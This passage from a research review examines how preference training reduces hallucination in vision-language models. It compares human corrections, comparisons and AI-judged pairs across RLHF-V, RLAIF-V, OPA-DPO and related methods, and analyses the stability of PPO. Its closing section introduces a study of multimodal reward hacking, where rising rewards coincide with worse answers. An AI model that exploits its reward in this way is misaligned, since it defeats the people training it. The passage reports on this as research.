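Without the image term, the segment and token terms together prevented hallucinations in only about five of 300 descriptions. Adding just the segment term to the image term prevented them in about 11. Weighting the changed words therefore probably helps, at least when combined with training on images. But each extra term also changes the overall strength of training, and the team chose the segment term's weight by its results on AMBER, one of their test benchmarks. The full method also lowered coverage on AMBER from 61.0% to 57.8%, while plain DPO left it unchanged, so some of the reduction in hallucinations may come from descriptions that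 mention less.

Studies of text-only models disagree about how much weighting tokens helps. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports an average score of 42.0 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.0 for plain DPO and 41.3 for the next best method, which also weights tokens. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports gains of 8.3% over DPO on both a mathematics test and a safety test, but the full method also changes the training schedule and the penalty for drift. When Huang and colleagues tested another token-weighting method, TI-DPO, it removed nearly all the benefit of preference training. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 9.9%, compared with 22.9% for plain DPO and 9.2% with no preference training.

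### Why 200 corrections matched 2,200 comparisons

Even if the weights matter little, a model could still learn more from corrected pairs than from compared ones. Yu and colleagues tested this by replacing their corrections with LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons about hallucination, keeping the same base model and measuring hallucination on MHumanEval. The estimate that one correction is as effective as 11 comparisons comes from this test. Using more than 200 corrections lowered the hallucination rate further.

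This is the best direct evidence that localised corrections teach vision-language models more efficiently, but the corrections addressed Muffin's own mistakes, while the comparisons mostly contained those of a version of LLaVA. This difference matters if, as Yang and colleagues argue, a model learns little through DPO from responses it would almost never write. The experiment can't separate the effect of localisation from the effect of which model wrote the responses.

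The preferred responses also differ in quality. An annotator who corrects a response tries to remove every error from it, whereas the preferred response in a comparison only has to be better than the other one and can still contain errors.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that this kind of difference matters most. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred responses in the training data and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. They show that the model with the lowest DPO loss satisfies

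$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO makes a response more likely if it is more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta=1$, then $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and only $\pi_w$ remains. The trained model then imitates the preferred responses, including their errors. In experiments with text-only models, better preferred responses consistently improved the results, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

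By this account, corrections could work better than comparisons because the corrected responses are more accurate, even if keeping the edits small made no difference. But the derivation assumes that preferred and rejected responses are independent. A corrected response is a near copy of the rejected one, so the theory doesn't rule out an extra benefit from small edits.

The prompts and annotators also differed. Some of the corrections were made to detailed descriptions, a task that also makes up about a third of MHumanEval, while LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons came from conversations. The experiment used no reward model or reinforcement learning, so it compares two kinds of data rather than comparing localised corrections with RLHF.

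### Why the comparison with LLaVA-RLHF is weaker still

The finished models differ even more than the two datasets. The table shows results from the RLHF-V paper. The first four rows give hallucination rates in percent (lower is better), and the three LLaVA-Bench rows give GPT-4's ratings of general quality (higher is better).

| | Muffin | RLHF-V | LLaVA-RLHF | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level | 50.5 | 12.2 | 38.1 | 13.6 |
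| Object HalBench, mention-level | 24.5 | 7.5 | 18.9 | 7.3 |
| MHumanEval, all errors | 74.7 | 55.5 | 72.6 | 45.9 |
| MMHal-Bench, human-graded | 68.8 | 52.1 | 65.6 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench, conversation | 89.3 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA-Bench, detailed description | 79.7 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 102.5 |
| LLaVA-Bench, complex reasoning | 97.7 | 91.6 | 111.4 | 106.7 |

RLHF-V hallucinated much less than LLaVA-RLHF, but it started from a different model, Muffin. Muffin uses the BEiT-3 image encoder and had trained on 180 million image-text pairs, then on 1.1 million instructions. RLHF-V took images of 448 by 448 pixels. LLaVA-RLHF used CLIP with images of 336 by 336 pixels and had much less instruction data, although its language model was a newer version of the one in Muffin. Before any training on feedback, Muffin made object errors in 33.6% of MHumanEval responses, compared with 37.7% for LLaVA-RLHF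 after its feedback training.

The two projects also had different aims. LLaVA-RLHF was trained partly for helpfulness, and it scored 20 points higher than RLHF-V on complex reasoning. Yu and colleagues write that their method doesn't sacrifice helpfulness, but RLHF-V scored lower than Muffin on detailed description and complex reasoning.

Yu and colleagues also credit the corrections with making RLHF-V less likely to mention objects just because they are typical of a scene. They compared the hallucination rate for typical objects in four types of scene, including living rooms, with the rate over all images. The rate for typical objects was higher by an average of 1.7 points for RLHF-V, 5.2 for LLaVA-RLHF and 5.0 for GPT-4V. They give no figure for Muffin, though, so it may already have had the smaller increase before it was trained on the corrections.

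### Do the corrections help other models?

When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to the original LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, and the number of hallucinations fell by 13.8%. If these figures refer to MHumanEval, the share of responses with an error fell from 80.8% to about 76%, a difference of seven responses. The same method had lowered Muffin's hallucination rate by 26%.

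One explanation is that the corrections addressed Muffin's mistakes, and LLaVA makes different ones. If so, part of RLHF-V's gain came from using the model's own responses rather than from localising the feedback. But LLaVA is also a weaker model, and the paper doesn't say whether LLaVA went through the VQAv2 stage. If it didn't, the fairer comparison is with the 15% reduction that Muffin achieved after VQAv2.

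Later results with the expanded dataset are better. Fu and colleagues found that plain DPO lowered LLaVA-1.6's response-level hallucination rate on AMBER from 48.6% to 38.9% without reducing coverage, although its rate on MMHal-Bench didn't improve. The TARS team found a similar reduction of about a quarter for LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER. Corrections can therefore help models that didn't write the original responses, but these experiments didn't test them against comparison data.

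### Cleaner tests in text

Research on text-only models has come closer to isolating the effect of small edits. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of preference pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. In the first set, GPT-4-turbo revised the model's own answer, with instructions to make minimal changes, and the revision was treated as the better answer. In the second, GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer from scratch, which was treated as better than the model's own. In the third, GPT-4-turbo chose between two answers from the model being trained, and in the fourth, between two answers from other models.

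The researchers trained with several losses, including DPO and their own APO-zero. DPO only requires the gap between preferred and rejected responses to widen, so both can become less likely. APO-zero makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The table shows the largest gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. Overlap is the share of distinct tokens that the two responses in a pair have in common.

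| Preference pairs | Overlap | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer and its revision | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Own answer and a new GPT-4-turbo answer | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| Two own answers, judged | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Two answers from other models, judged | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |

Revisions did far better than new answers with both losses. The rejected responses were the same and GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred responses in both cases, so the quality of the preferred responses alone is unlikely to explain the difference. This is good evidence that keeping the preferred response close to the rejected one helps. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think new answers differ from the rejected ones in many irrelevant ways, and that the model learns these differences.

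The most relevant comparison for RLHF is between revisions and judged pairs of the model's own answers. Revisions did better with the APO-zero loss and worse with DPO. On a second set of questions, the gains with APO-zero were much closer, at 5.95 points for revisions and 5.35 for judged pairs. These figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints in each training run, which adds to the uncertainty. The revisions shared only slightly more tokens with the original than a second answer from the same model did, so they weren't very small edits. RLHF-V's annotators changed far less of each response. Any advantage of the revisions over judged pairs may therefore come from GPT-4-turbo's knowledge rather than from localisation.

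*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) varied the size of the edits directly. Annotators read pairs of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, marked passages they liked or disliked, gave reasons, and chose the better answer. This took only 9% longer than just choosing the better answer. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, producing a chain of gradually improved answers. The model wrote both the original answers and the rewrites, so the study largely avoids the problem of learning from another model's responses.

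The researchers trained versions of the model on different pairs from this data. People compared the versions' answers, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo from people | Elo from an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two answers, compared by people | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
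| Original and version with first passage fixed | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and version with all passages fixed | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring versions, one passage apart | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring versions, one passage apart | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Rewrites worked better than comparisons. The model trained on full rewrites scored 1612, against 1465 for the one trained on comparisons, which means people would prefer it about 70% of the time. But making the edits smaller made no detectable difference. With 277 pairs each, people rated changing one passage at a time slightly higher than changing all of them, and the AI judge rated it slightly lower. Fixing only the first disliked passage did worse than using edits from throughout the answers, so varied edits seem to matter more than small ones.

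The human ratings are imprecise because they rest on 263 comparisons of answers to 40 prompts. CH-Wang and colleagues also chose the loss that worked best for each kind of pair, using DPO for comparisons and a loss related to APO-zero for all the edits. That seems fair, but it means the losses differed as well as the data. Their answers were long, and the annotators could dislike anything about them. A hallucination in an image description is often just a word or two, so small edits may matter more there.

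Researchers can also keep the learning algorithm fixed and change only how finely they divide the reward. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) did this with GRPO for models that find a document by generating its identifier token by token. Rewarding each token separately, rather than the identifier as a whole, raised the share of searches with the right document in first place from 39.1% to 39.6% on one dataset and from 48.8% to 50.0% on another. For image descriptions, *Beyond Saying Less* reports a much larger gain from rewarding parts of sentences. Its method scored 82.8 on AMBER for accuracy and coverage combined, compared with 69.9 for ordinary GRPO.

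### What a decisive experiment would hold constant

To isolate the effect of localisation, researchers would need to start every version from the same vision-language model, after any tuning on data such as VQAv2. That model would write two responses to each prompt. Annotators with the same training would then either choose the better response or correct the errors in one of them. This would remove the differences in base model, prompts, annotators and source of responses that affect RLHF-V's results.

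Corrected responses would still be more accurate than those that merely won a comparison. To separate the effect of accuracy from that of small edits, the researchers could have the same model fully reword each corrected response without changing its facts. They would then train on pairs in which the reworded version is preferred and the original response is rejected. The preferred response would be just as accurate as the correction but share few words with the original. If the small edits worked better than these pairs, localisation would be the likely reason. If both worked equally well, the benefit of corrections would come from the accuracy of the preferred responses.

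The researchers would also have to tune the loss and $\beta$ separately for each kind of data, using examples outside the test set. They could then train with and without extra weight on the corrected words. They would need to compare the kinds of feedback both at equal annotation time and at equal numbers of pairs, and measure coverage as well as hallucination.

The test set would have to be much larger than MHumanEval. Suppose that about 56% of responses contain a hallucination and that the researchers test each model on separate prompts. They would need nearly 10,000 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 400 from each. With 146, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more. Using the same prompts for both models would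 reduce these numbers, by an amount that depends on how often the models fail on the same images.

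## Can AI models write the feedback instead of people?

Human corrections address the mistakes of the model that wrote the original responses, so each new model may need a new set. To avoid that expense, many teams since late 2023 have used AI models to find the errors, write the corrections or choose between responses. Their results suggest that AI can do much of this work, and that a model learns best from responses close to what it would write itself. That closeness may matter more than whether a person or an AI judged the responses.

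### GPT-4 as the annotator

*Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes HA-DPO, a method that uses GPT-4 to correct a vision-language model's descriptions of images. GPT-4 worked from text alone. For each of 2,000 photographs, it received the model's description and human annotations from Visual Genome, a dataset that lists an average of 21 objects, 18 attributes and 18 relationships per image. It then identified the false sentences and rewrote them.

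After training for a while on the original and corrected descriptions, the model could no longer answer questions and repeated the same word or sentence. GPT-4's text differed from the model's in style as well as accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the difference in style was dominating the training. They therefore had GPT-4 rewrite both the accurate and inaccurate descriptions in a similar style. This fixed the problem, but the rejected responses were no longer in the model's own words.

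The gains were small. HA-DPO lowered the share of false sentences in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions from 36.7% to 34.0%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

GPT-4 also made mistakes. Zhao and colleagues checked its judgements on about 250 sentences by hand. When GPT-4 had only the Visual Genome annotations, 88.8% of the sentences it called hallucinated were wrong. When people added more facts about each image, this rose to 97.8%. The training data didn't have the extra facts, so perhaps one in nine of the sentences GPT-4 "corrected" there was already accurate.

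### A detector and a rewriter

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, divided the annotator's job between two open models. First, GPT-4 and GPT-4V labelled a set of sentences with the type of each error, the reason it was wrong and a severity score, where 1 meant a minor detail and 3 meant an error that changes how the reader understands the scene. The team trained a vision-language model on these labels to detect errors in new responses. LLaVA-1.5-13B then rewrote each response using the detector's findings.

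Training on the resulting pairs lowered LLaVA-1.5's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 46.3% to 5.3%. When LLaVA rewrote the responses without the detector's findings, the rate fell only to 42.1%. The rewriter could apparently fix errors once the detector had located them, but it was poor at finding them on its own.

On a set of segments the team labelled by hand, the detector classified 87.3% correctly, compared with 63.3% for GPT-4V. The reported precision and recall imply that about 54% of the segments contained an error, so calling every segment wrong would have scored 54%. GPT-4V came close to doing that, catching nearly every error but also flagging more than three-quarters of the accurate segments. GPT-4V supplied some of the detector's training labels. The detector may have outperformed it because other labels came from GPT-4 working with Visual Genome's human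 annotations. On another benchmark the gap was smaller, at 86.9% to 80.8%.

The method's full name is hallucination severity-aware DPO, or HSA-DPO, because it multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a severity weight $S$. In the notation of the DPO loss, the margin becomes

$$M=\beta\big[\log\rho(y_w)-S\log\rho(y_l)\big],$$

where $S$ is the total severity of the errors divided by the number of sentences. A four-sentence description with one invented object (severity 3) has $S=0.75$, and one with a slightly wrong colour (severity 1) has $S=0.25$. The weight applies to the whole response, so it doesn't tell the model which sentence was wrong. In both cases it is also below the 1 that plain DPO uses, so serious errors count more than minor ones but less than they would without the weight.

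The weight made little difference. Without it, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 6.7% instead of 5.3%, a difference of about four descriptions if the team used the usual 300. Most of the benefit came from finding and rewriting the errors.

Xiao and colleagues estimate that 16,000 pairs cost $600 with their method, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $4,800 with people. The human estimate comes to 30 cents per item, the same as LLaVA-RLHF paid per comparison. Careful human corrections would probably cost more, so the saving may be larger than they estimate.

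### Judging one claim at a time

Some of the researchers behind RLHF-V later developed a method that needs neither human annotators nor a commercial model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, built preference pairs as follows:

1. The model in training answers the same prompt several times. Only the random seed changes, so the responses have a similar style.
2. A small language model splits each response into atomic claims, which are single statements of fact, and leaves out opinions.
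3. The same small model turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. A vision-language model called the labeller answers each question about the image. It rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes".
5. The response with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. The team uses at most two pairs per prompt and drops some pairs so that preferred and rejected responses are about equally long on average.
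6. The model trains on the pairs with plain DPO. The process then starts again with new responses from the updated model, for four rounds of 4,000 prompts each.

Suppose one description of a living room invents a clock and miscounts the cats, and another only miscounts the cats. The labeller checks each claim and rejects two in the first description and one in the second, so the second wins. But the resulting pair only compares whole responses, and doesn't record that the invented clock was the difference between them.

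With LLaVA-NeXT, a 34-billion-parameter model, as the labeller, the method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.5% to 10.5%. On MHumanEval, which people grade, the rate fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. The labeller's rates were 12.6% and 53.4%, so the trained model hallucinated less than its labeller on both benchmarks. In a second experiment, OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, labelled its own responses. Its rate on MHumanEval fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, below GPT-4V's 45.9%.

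#### How well does the labeller agree with people?

The team checked whether people agreed with the labeller's choice of the better response. They compared the claim-by-claim method with asking the labeller for one overall score, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the pairs from each method.

| How the AI judged the responses | Agreement with people | Object HalBench, response-level |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
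| LLaVA-NeXT, one overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| OmniLMM, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V preferences from an existing dataset | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Training on overall scores hardly changed the original rate of 54.5%. Splitting the responses into claims made the same labeller useful, probably because answering a yes/no question about one fact is much easier than weighing a dozen facts at once.

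The 96.7% figure is less certain than it looks. Ties count as agreement, and the paper doesn't give the number of pairs. All the percentages for the team's own methods are multiples of one-thirtieth, so the sample may have been as small as 30. In that case, people agreed with 29 of the 30 choices, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. The figure also measures agreement about which response is better, not about individual claims, and a labeller can misjudge several claims but still pick the better response.

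The team also tried scoring responses by the share of claims rejected instead of the number. Agreement fell to 83.3%, and the hallucination rate after training was about twice as high. But counting rejected claims favours a response with one wrong claim out of three over a response with two wrong out of 20, even though the second conveys far more. Matching the average lengths limits this, although remarks about the mood of a scene can still fill space in a response because they don't count as claims. The loss of content seems small in practice. When Yang and colleagues retested the model on AMBER, its coverage had fallen from 51.6% to 50.4%.

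### Do AI preferences beat human corrections?

RLAIF-V compares its pairs with the human corrections from RLHF-V by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on three kinds of pairs, using the same prompts. The last column is accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions, which was 73.5% before training.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Object HalBench, response-level | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | Original, by another model | 28.5% | 76.4% |
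| LLaVA-1.5's own, fewer rejected claims | LLaVA-1.5's own, more rejected claims | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Human correction | LLaVA-1.5's own | 25.7% | 73.3% |

The AI-judged pairs did far better, but this doesn't show that AI judges are better than people. None of the responses in the RLHF-V dataset came from LLaVA-1.5. Muffin wrote 38.7% of them, the original LLaVA 28.8%, and three other models the rest. The human corrections therefore fixed other models' mistakes, while the AI judged LLaVA-1.5's own. The amounts of data may also have differed. The AI method can produce two pairs per prompt, and the paper doesn't report how many pairs were used in this comparison.

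The third row is the most informative. The team kept LLaVA-1.5's own rejected responses but replaced the preferred ones with human-corrected text, which they considered more accurate. The hallucination rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. According to Pan and colleagues' theory, better preferred responses should have helped. The team argues that because the two responses now differed in style, the model learned superficial patterns instead of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem earlier with GPT-4's rewrites.

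This row doesn't test localised corrections either. A corrected Muffin response and a separate LLaVA-1.5 response share little wording, so the pair lacks the small differences that are supposed to make corrections efficient. The experiment has no fourth condition in which people correct LLaVA-1.5's own responses, so we don't know whether human corrections would have matched the AI-judged pairs.

### Why unfamiliar text is hard to learn

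A response is on-policy if the model being trained is likely to produce it, and off-policy otherwise. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can hardly learn off-policy corrections because of the KL penalty. The ideal model only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so if a response's original probability is zero, no reward can raise it.

A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the problem is how DPO's training signal fades. The size of each update is proportional to

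$$\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big),$$

which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the preferred response becomes likelier relative to the reference model. Suppose a corrected sentence has 20 words, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.1%. If training raises each to 1%, the sentence as a whole becomes $10^{20}$ times likelier. With $\beta=0.1$ and no change in the rejected sentence, the update weight falls to 0.01. DPO has almost stopped learning from the pair, but the model would still practically never write the sentence. The loss measures improvement over the reference model and takes no account of how unlikely the sentence still is.

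Yang and colleagues' method, on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), makes the model more likely to produce the corrections before DPO begins. The model writes responses, and GPT-4V scores each sentence and revises the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. The researchers then fine-tune the model to imitate the revised responses and reference answers. The fine-tuned model becomes both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, so the KL penalty no longer discourages the model from producing the corrected text.

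The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 4,800 items, in percent.

| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, response-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO (OPA-DPO) | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |

Each step on its own lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER by about a third, and together they lowered it by two-thirds. In the same tests, RLAIF-V's model had rates of 16.2% on AMBER and 16.0% on Object HalBench, after training on 16,000 items. But OPA-DPO also benefited from RLAIF-V's earlier AI feedback, because its reference answers were preferred responses from the RLAIF-V dataset.

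The fine-tuning result seems to contradict RLHF-V's finding that imitating GPT-4V's descriptions increased hallucination. The results probably differ because GPT-4V wrote those descriptions from scratch, whereas here it made small changes to the model's own responses. Coverage rose slightly after fine-tuning and fell only with DPO.

Familiarity may not explain the whole gain. The model trained with both fine-tuning and DPO moved much further from the original than the one trained with DPO alone, with an average KL divergence per token of 0.371 compared with 0.039 on 200 heavily revised responses. Fine-tuning also started with a learning rate 20 times as high as DPO's. Perhaps DPO alone would have done better with a weaker penalty or a higher learning rate, but Yang and colleagues don't report testing this.

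### Does the argument apply to edits of a few words?

The argument is much weaker for small edits. The 20-word sentence was hard to learn because 20 small increases added up to a large margin, which shut down the training signal. If an annotator changes one word and its probability rises tenfold, the margin grows by only 0.23 and the update weight falls from 0.5 to 0.44, so DPO keeps training on the edit. The model wrote the words before the edit, so they are already likely, and most of the words after it probably remain likely too.

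A small edit can still be off-policy if the model gives the right word a very low probability. For example, if the model can't make out a framed picture on the wall, it may give "framed" a probability of one in a million. In that case the problem is the model's vision, and fine-tuning on the correction could teach it to mention pictures it can't see.

By contrast, Yang and colleagues chose 200 "significantly revised" responses to show that DPO hardly changes the probability of corrected text, and they give no separate figures for light edits. They also call effective learning from off-policy responses "nearly impossible". This is too strong, because training on RLHF-V's corrections of other models' responses roughly halved LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench in the RLAIF-V experiment. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) makes the milder claim that off-policy data are inefficient for DPO.

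HSA-DPO is another exception. Yang and colleagues classify its rewrites as off-policy, and it has no fine-tuning step. But in their own comparison of 13B models, its hallucination rate on AMBER was 13.4%, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%. One reason may be that LLaVA-1.5-13B was both the rewriter and the model being trained, so the wording of the corrections was close to the model's own. If so, corrections don't have to be the model's own responses as long as they are worded similarly.

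### Choosing between the model's own sentences

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SENTINEL, a method that localises feedback without rewriting anything. SENTINEL builds a description one sentence at a time. The model generates several versions of the next sentence, and a parser extracts the objects they mention. Two object detectors check the image for each object. The method counts an object as hallucinated if neither detector finds it, and ignores the object if the detectors disagree.

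SENTINEL pairs a sentence that mentions only confirmed objects with one that mentions a hallucinated object. It then adds the accurate sentence to the description and repeats the process for the next sentence. In DPO training, the description so far is part of the prompt, so only the two competing sentences enter the loss. The pairs are on-policy and localised, although the two sentences can differ in more than the error.

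Working from the beginning of the description can also prevent later errors. Peng and colleagues found that hallucinations become more common as a description goes on, and that removing one from the second sentence made later ones less likely. If the model never mentions the clock, it won't describe the time shown on it.

SENTINEL lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rates by about 92% on Object HalBench and 65% on AMBER, without lowering its scores on general visual questions. But object detectors only check whether something is there, not positions, actions or most attributes, and nearly 60% of RLHF-V's corrections concerned something other than objects. *HII-DPO* (2026) has the same limitation because it also uses an object detector to check the model's own responses. It cuts the pairs down to the hallucinated sentences too, but adds images designed to provoke hallucinations.

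### Giving the model hints

Choosing among a model's own responses works only if some of them are good. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) makes good responses more likely by giving the model hints about the image. In its method, ViPSy, the model captions a photograph several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each caption. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists what each new picture has in common with the photograph, and the details that recur across these lists become the hint. The model then writes eight descriptions with the hint in its prompt, and the judge picks the most and least accurate. DPO training uses these two descriptions with the hint removed from the prompt, so the model has to learn to describe the image as accurately without it.

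Nam and Jeong also ran one of the best-controlled tests of the on-policy argument, keeping the hints the same and changing only which model wrote the descriptions. The scores are averages of five hallucination measures, and lower scores are better.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Average hallucination score |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.2 |
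| GPT-5 mini | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 learned far more from its own descriptions than from those written by much stronger models. The comparison used whole descriptions by different models, so it is only weak evidence about small corrections.

Nam and Jeong also retested earlier methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The hallucination rates are the percentages of responses that contain a hallucination. CV-Bench is a general test of visual understanding, and higher scores are better.

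| Method | Who finds the errors | Object HalBench | AMBER | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 51.3 | 36.8 | 61.9 |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4 with human annotations | 39.0 | 30.9 | 61.4 |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT | 8.6 | 15.8 | 42.4 |
| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V | 8.6 | 13.7 | 59.5 |
| SENTINEL | Two object detectors | 5.3 | 13.6 | 61.9 |
| ViPSy | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.0 | 9.6 | 64.4 |

Differences of a few points are weak evidence that one method is better than another, because different teams get different results for the same method. On Object HalBench, Yang and colleagues measured hallucination rates of 54.0% for HA-DPO and 16.0% for RLAIF-V. The comparison also doesn't account for how much of each image the responses describe, so some methods may have improved their scores partly by describing less.

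RLAIF-V's score fell by nearly 20 points on CV-Bench. Peng and colleagues found a similar problem on HallusionBench, a test of visual reasoning, where RLAIF-V's accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 46.9% for the original model. However, RLAIF-V's own paper reported a small improvement on a different general test, MMStar. AI feedback can therefore reduce hallucination while damaging abilities that its developers didn't test.

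The gains are also much smaller for newer models, which already hallucinate less. ViPSy lowered the average hallucination score from 9.5 to 8.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 8.7 to 6.8 for InternVL3.5-8B.

### What are people still needed for?

An AI judge may have the same blind spots as the model it judges. In Chen and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5 failed to catch many of the nonexistent objects in its own descriptions. A model that judges its own claims would leave those errors in place.

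Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve this. Nam and Jeong found that two other AI judges made the same choices as Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 98.4% and 95.8% of cases, so the choice of judge made little difference. But judges that share a bias, such as a tendency to expect a clock in a living room, would also agree with each other. Nam and Jeong report no comparison with human choices.

Methods that choose among a model's own responses also struggle with its most persistent errors. If the model invents the clock 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent responses leaves it out is

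$$1-0.95^8\approx 34\%.$$

If the model invents the clock 99% of the time, the chance is 8%. When every response contains the clock, no pair can teach the model to leave it out, however good the judge is. A person who corrects the response can remove the clock every time, and an AI that rewrites the response can do the same if it notices the error.

Many of the automated systems also still depend on human work. HA-DPO and HSA-DPO use Visual Genome's annotations. RLAIF-V found that GPT-4V often misjudged which objects were present and how many there were, so its new benchmark, RefoMB, has GPT-4 grade responses against long written descriptions of the images rather than the images themselves. GPT-4V and GPT-4 drafted these descriptions, and people corrected and expanded them over at least three rounds. People agreed with 96 of 100 of GPT-4's verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 on MMHal-Bench,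 where it had less information about the images.

GPT-4V dates from 2023, and newer judges probably make fewer such mistakes, but measuring how many they make still requires labels from people who have looked at the images. Measurement takes far fewer labels than training, so a team could use AI for most of the feedback and have people check a sample and correct the errors that the model makes almost every time. Some evidence suggests that human and AI feedback complement each other. Adding RLHF-V's human corrections to RLAIF-V's AI-judged pairs reduced hallucination further, although some of that reduction may come from having more data.

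## Which method trains more stably?

Researchers often call direct training on preference pairs more stable than RLHF. Yu and colleagues do so in the RLHF-V paper, but they never ran PPO on their corrections. They only compared their finished model with LLaVA-RLHF, which differed in much more than the algorithm.

The claim is also hard to assess because "stable" can mean three things:

- The run doesn't diverge. When a run diverges, its updates get out of control and the model may end up writing repetitive or meaningless text.
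- The result doesn't depend on delicate settings, such as the learning rate, the random seed or the drift penalty $\beta$.
- The training score keeps tracking real quality. A run can look perfectly smooth while the model learns to exploit its reward.

Training directly on corrections is easier to run than PPO and leaves no reward model to exploit. But DPO and its variants can make the corrected response less likely, and small edits may increase this risk.

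### How easily does a PPO run go wrong?

PPO learns from responses the model has just written, so a bad update also worsens the data for the next one. Bad updates are more likely because each response gets only one score. If the value model predicts poorly, that score raises or lowers the probability of almost every token together, so a misleading score on a long response changes the model more than the same score on a short one.

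PPO can still run to completion on vision-language models. LLaVA-RLHF trained for about 500 rounds, and STEP3-VL-10B for 300 rounds of RLHF. But papers seldom describe failed runs, so these successes don't show how often PPO fails.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured PPO's stability in more detail in *S2T-RLHF*, though only on text. They trained the language model Gemma-2-9B with one score per response and with three ways of dividing that score. The first divided it among sentences and the second among tokens. The third, their own method, divided it among sentences and then, within limits, among each sentence's tokens. They estimated each sentence's contribution by replacing the sentence with alternatives and measuring how the reward changed.

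In the first 1,000 steps, PPO's objective changed by an average of 0.0113 per step with one score per response, 0.0062 with token scores, 0.0013 with sentence scores and 0.0010 with the combined method. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, the four averages were much closer, ranging from 0.0072 to 0.0111. The reported spread is up to 17 times the average, which is more than three seeds can produce in a quantity that is never negative, so it presumably includes variation between steps. Sentence scores seem to make early training smoother, but these figures aren't enough to establish it.

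The team also raised the learning rate from its usual $3\times10^{-6}$ to as much as $10^{-5}$. Token scores then made the model drift fastest from the reference model and fluctuate most. In one run at the highest rate, about three times the usual one, two earlier token-level methods kept drifting while their reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. Ordinary PPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than token-level scoring did, so finer rewards can make training less stable.

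The token-level methods had to guess which words accounted for a score that someone gave to the whole response, and their guesses added noise. An annotator who corrects "a clock" has already identified the wrong words, so this result isn't evidence against localised corrections.

### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

Stable training is of little use if the reward stops tracking quality. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* studied this problem in Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The experiments used automatic rewards, with GRPO and two related algorithms rather than PPO, so they don't test RLHF itself. But a reward model trained on human comparisons is also imperfect, and it can stop tracking quality too.

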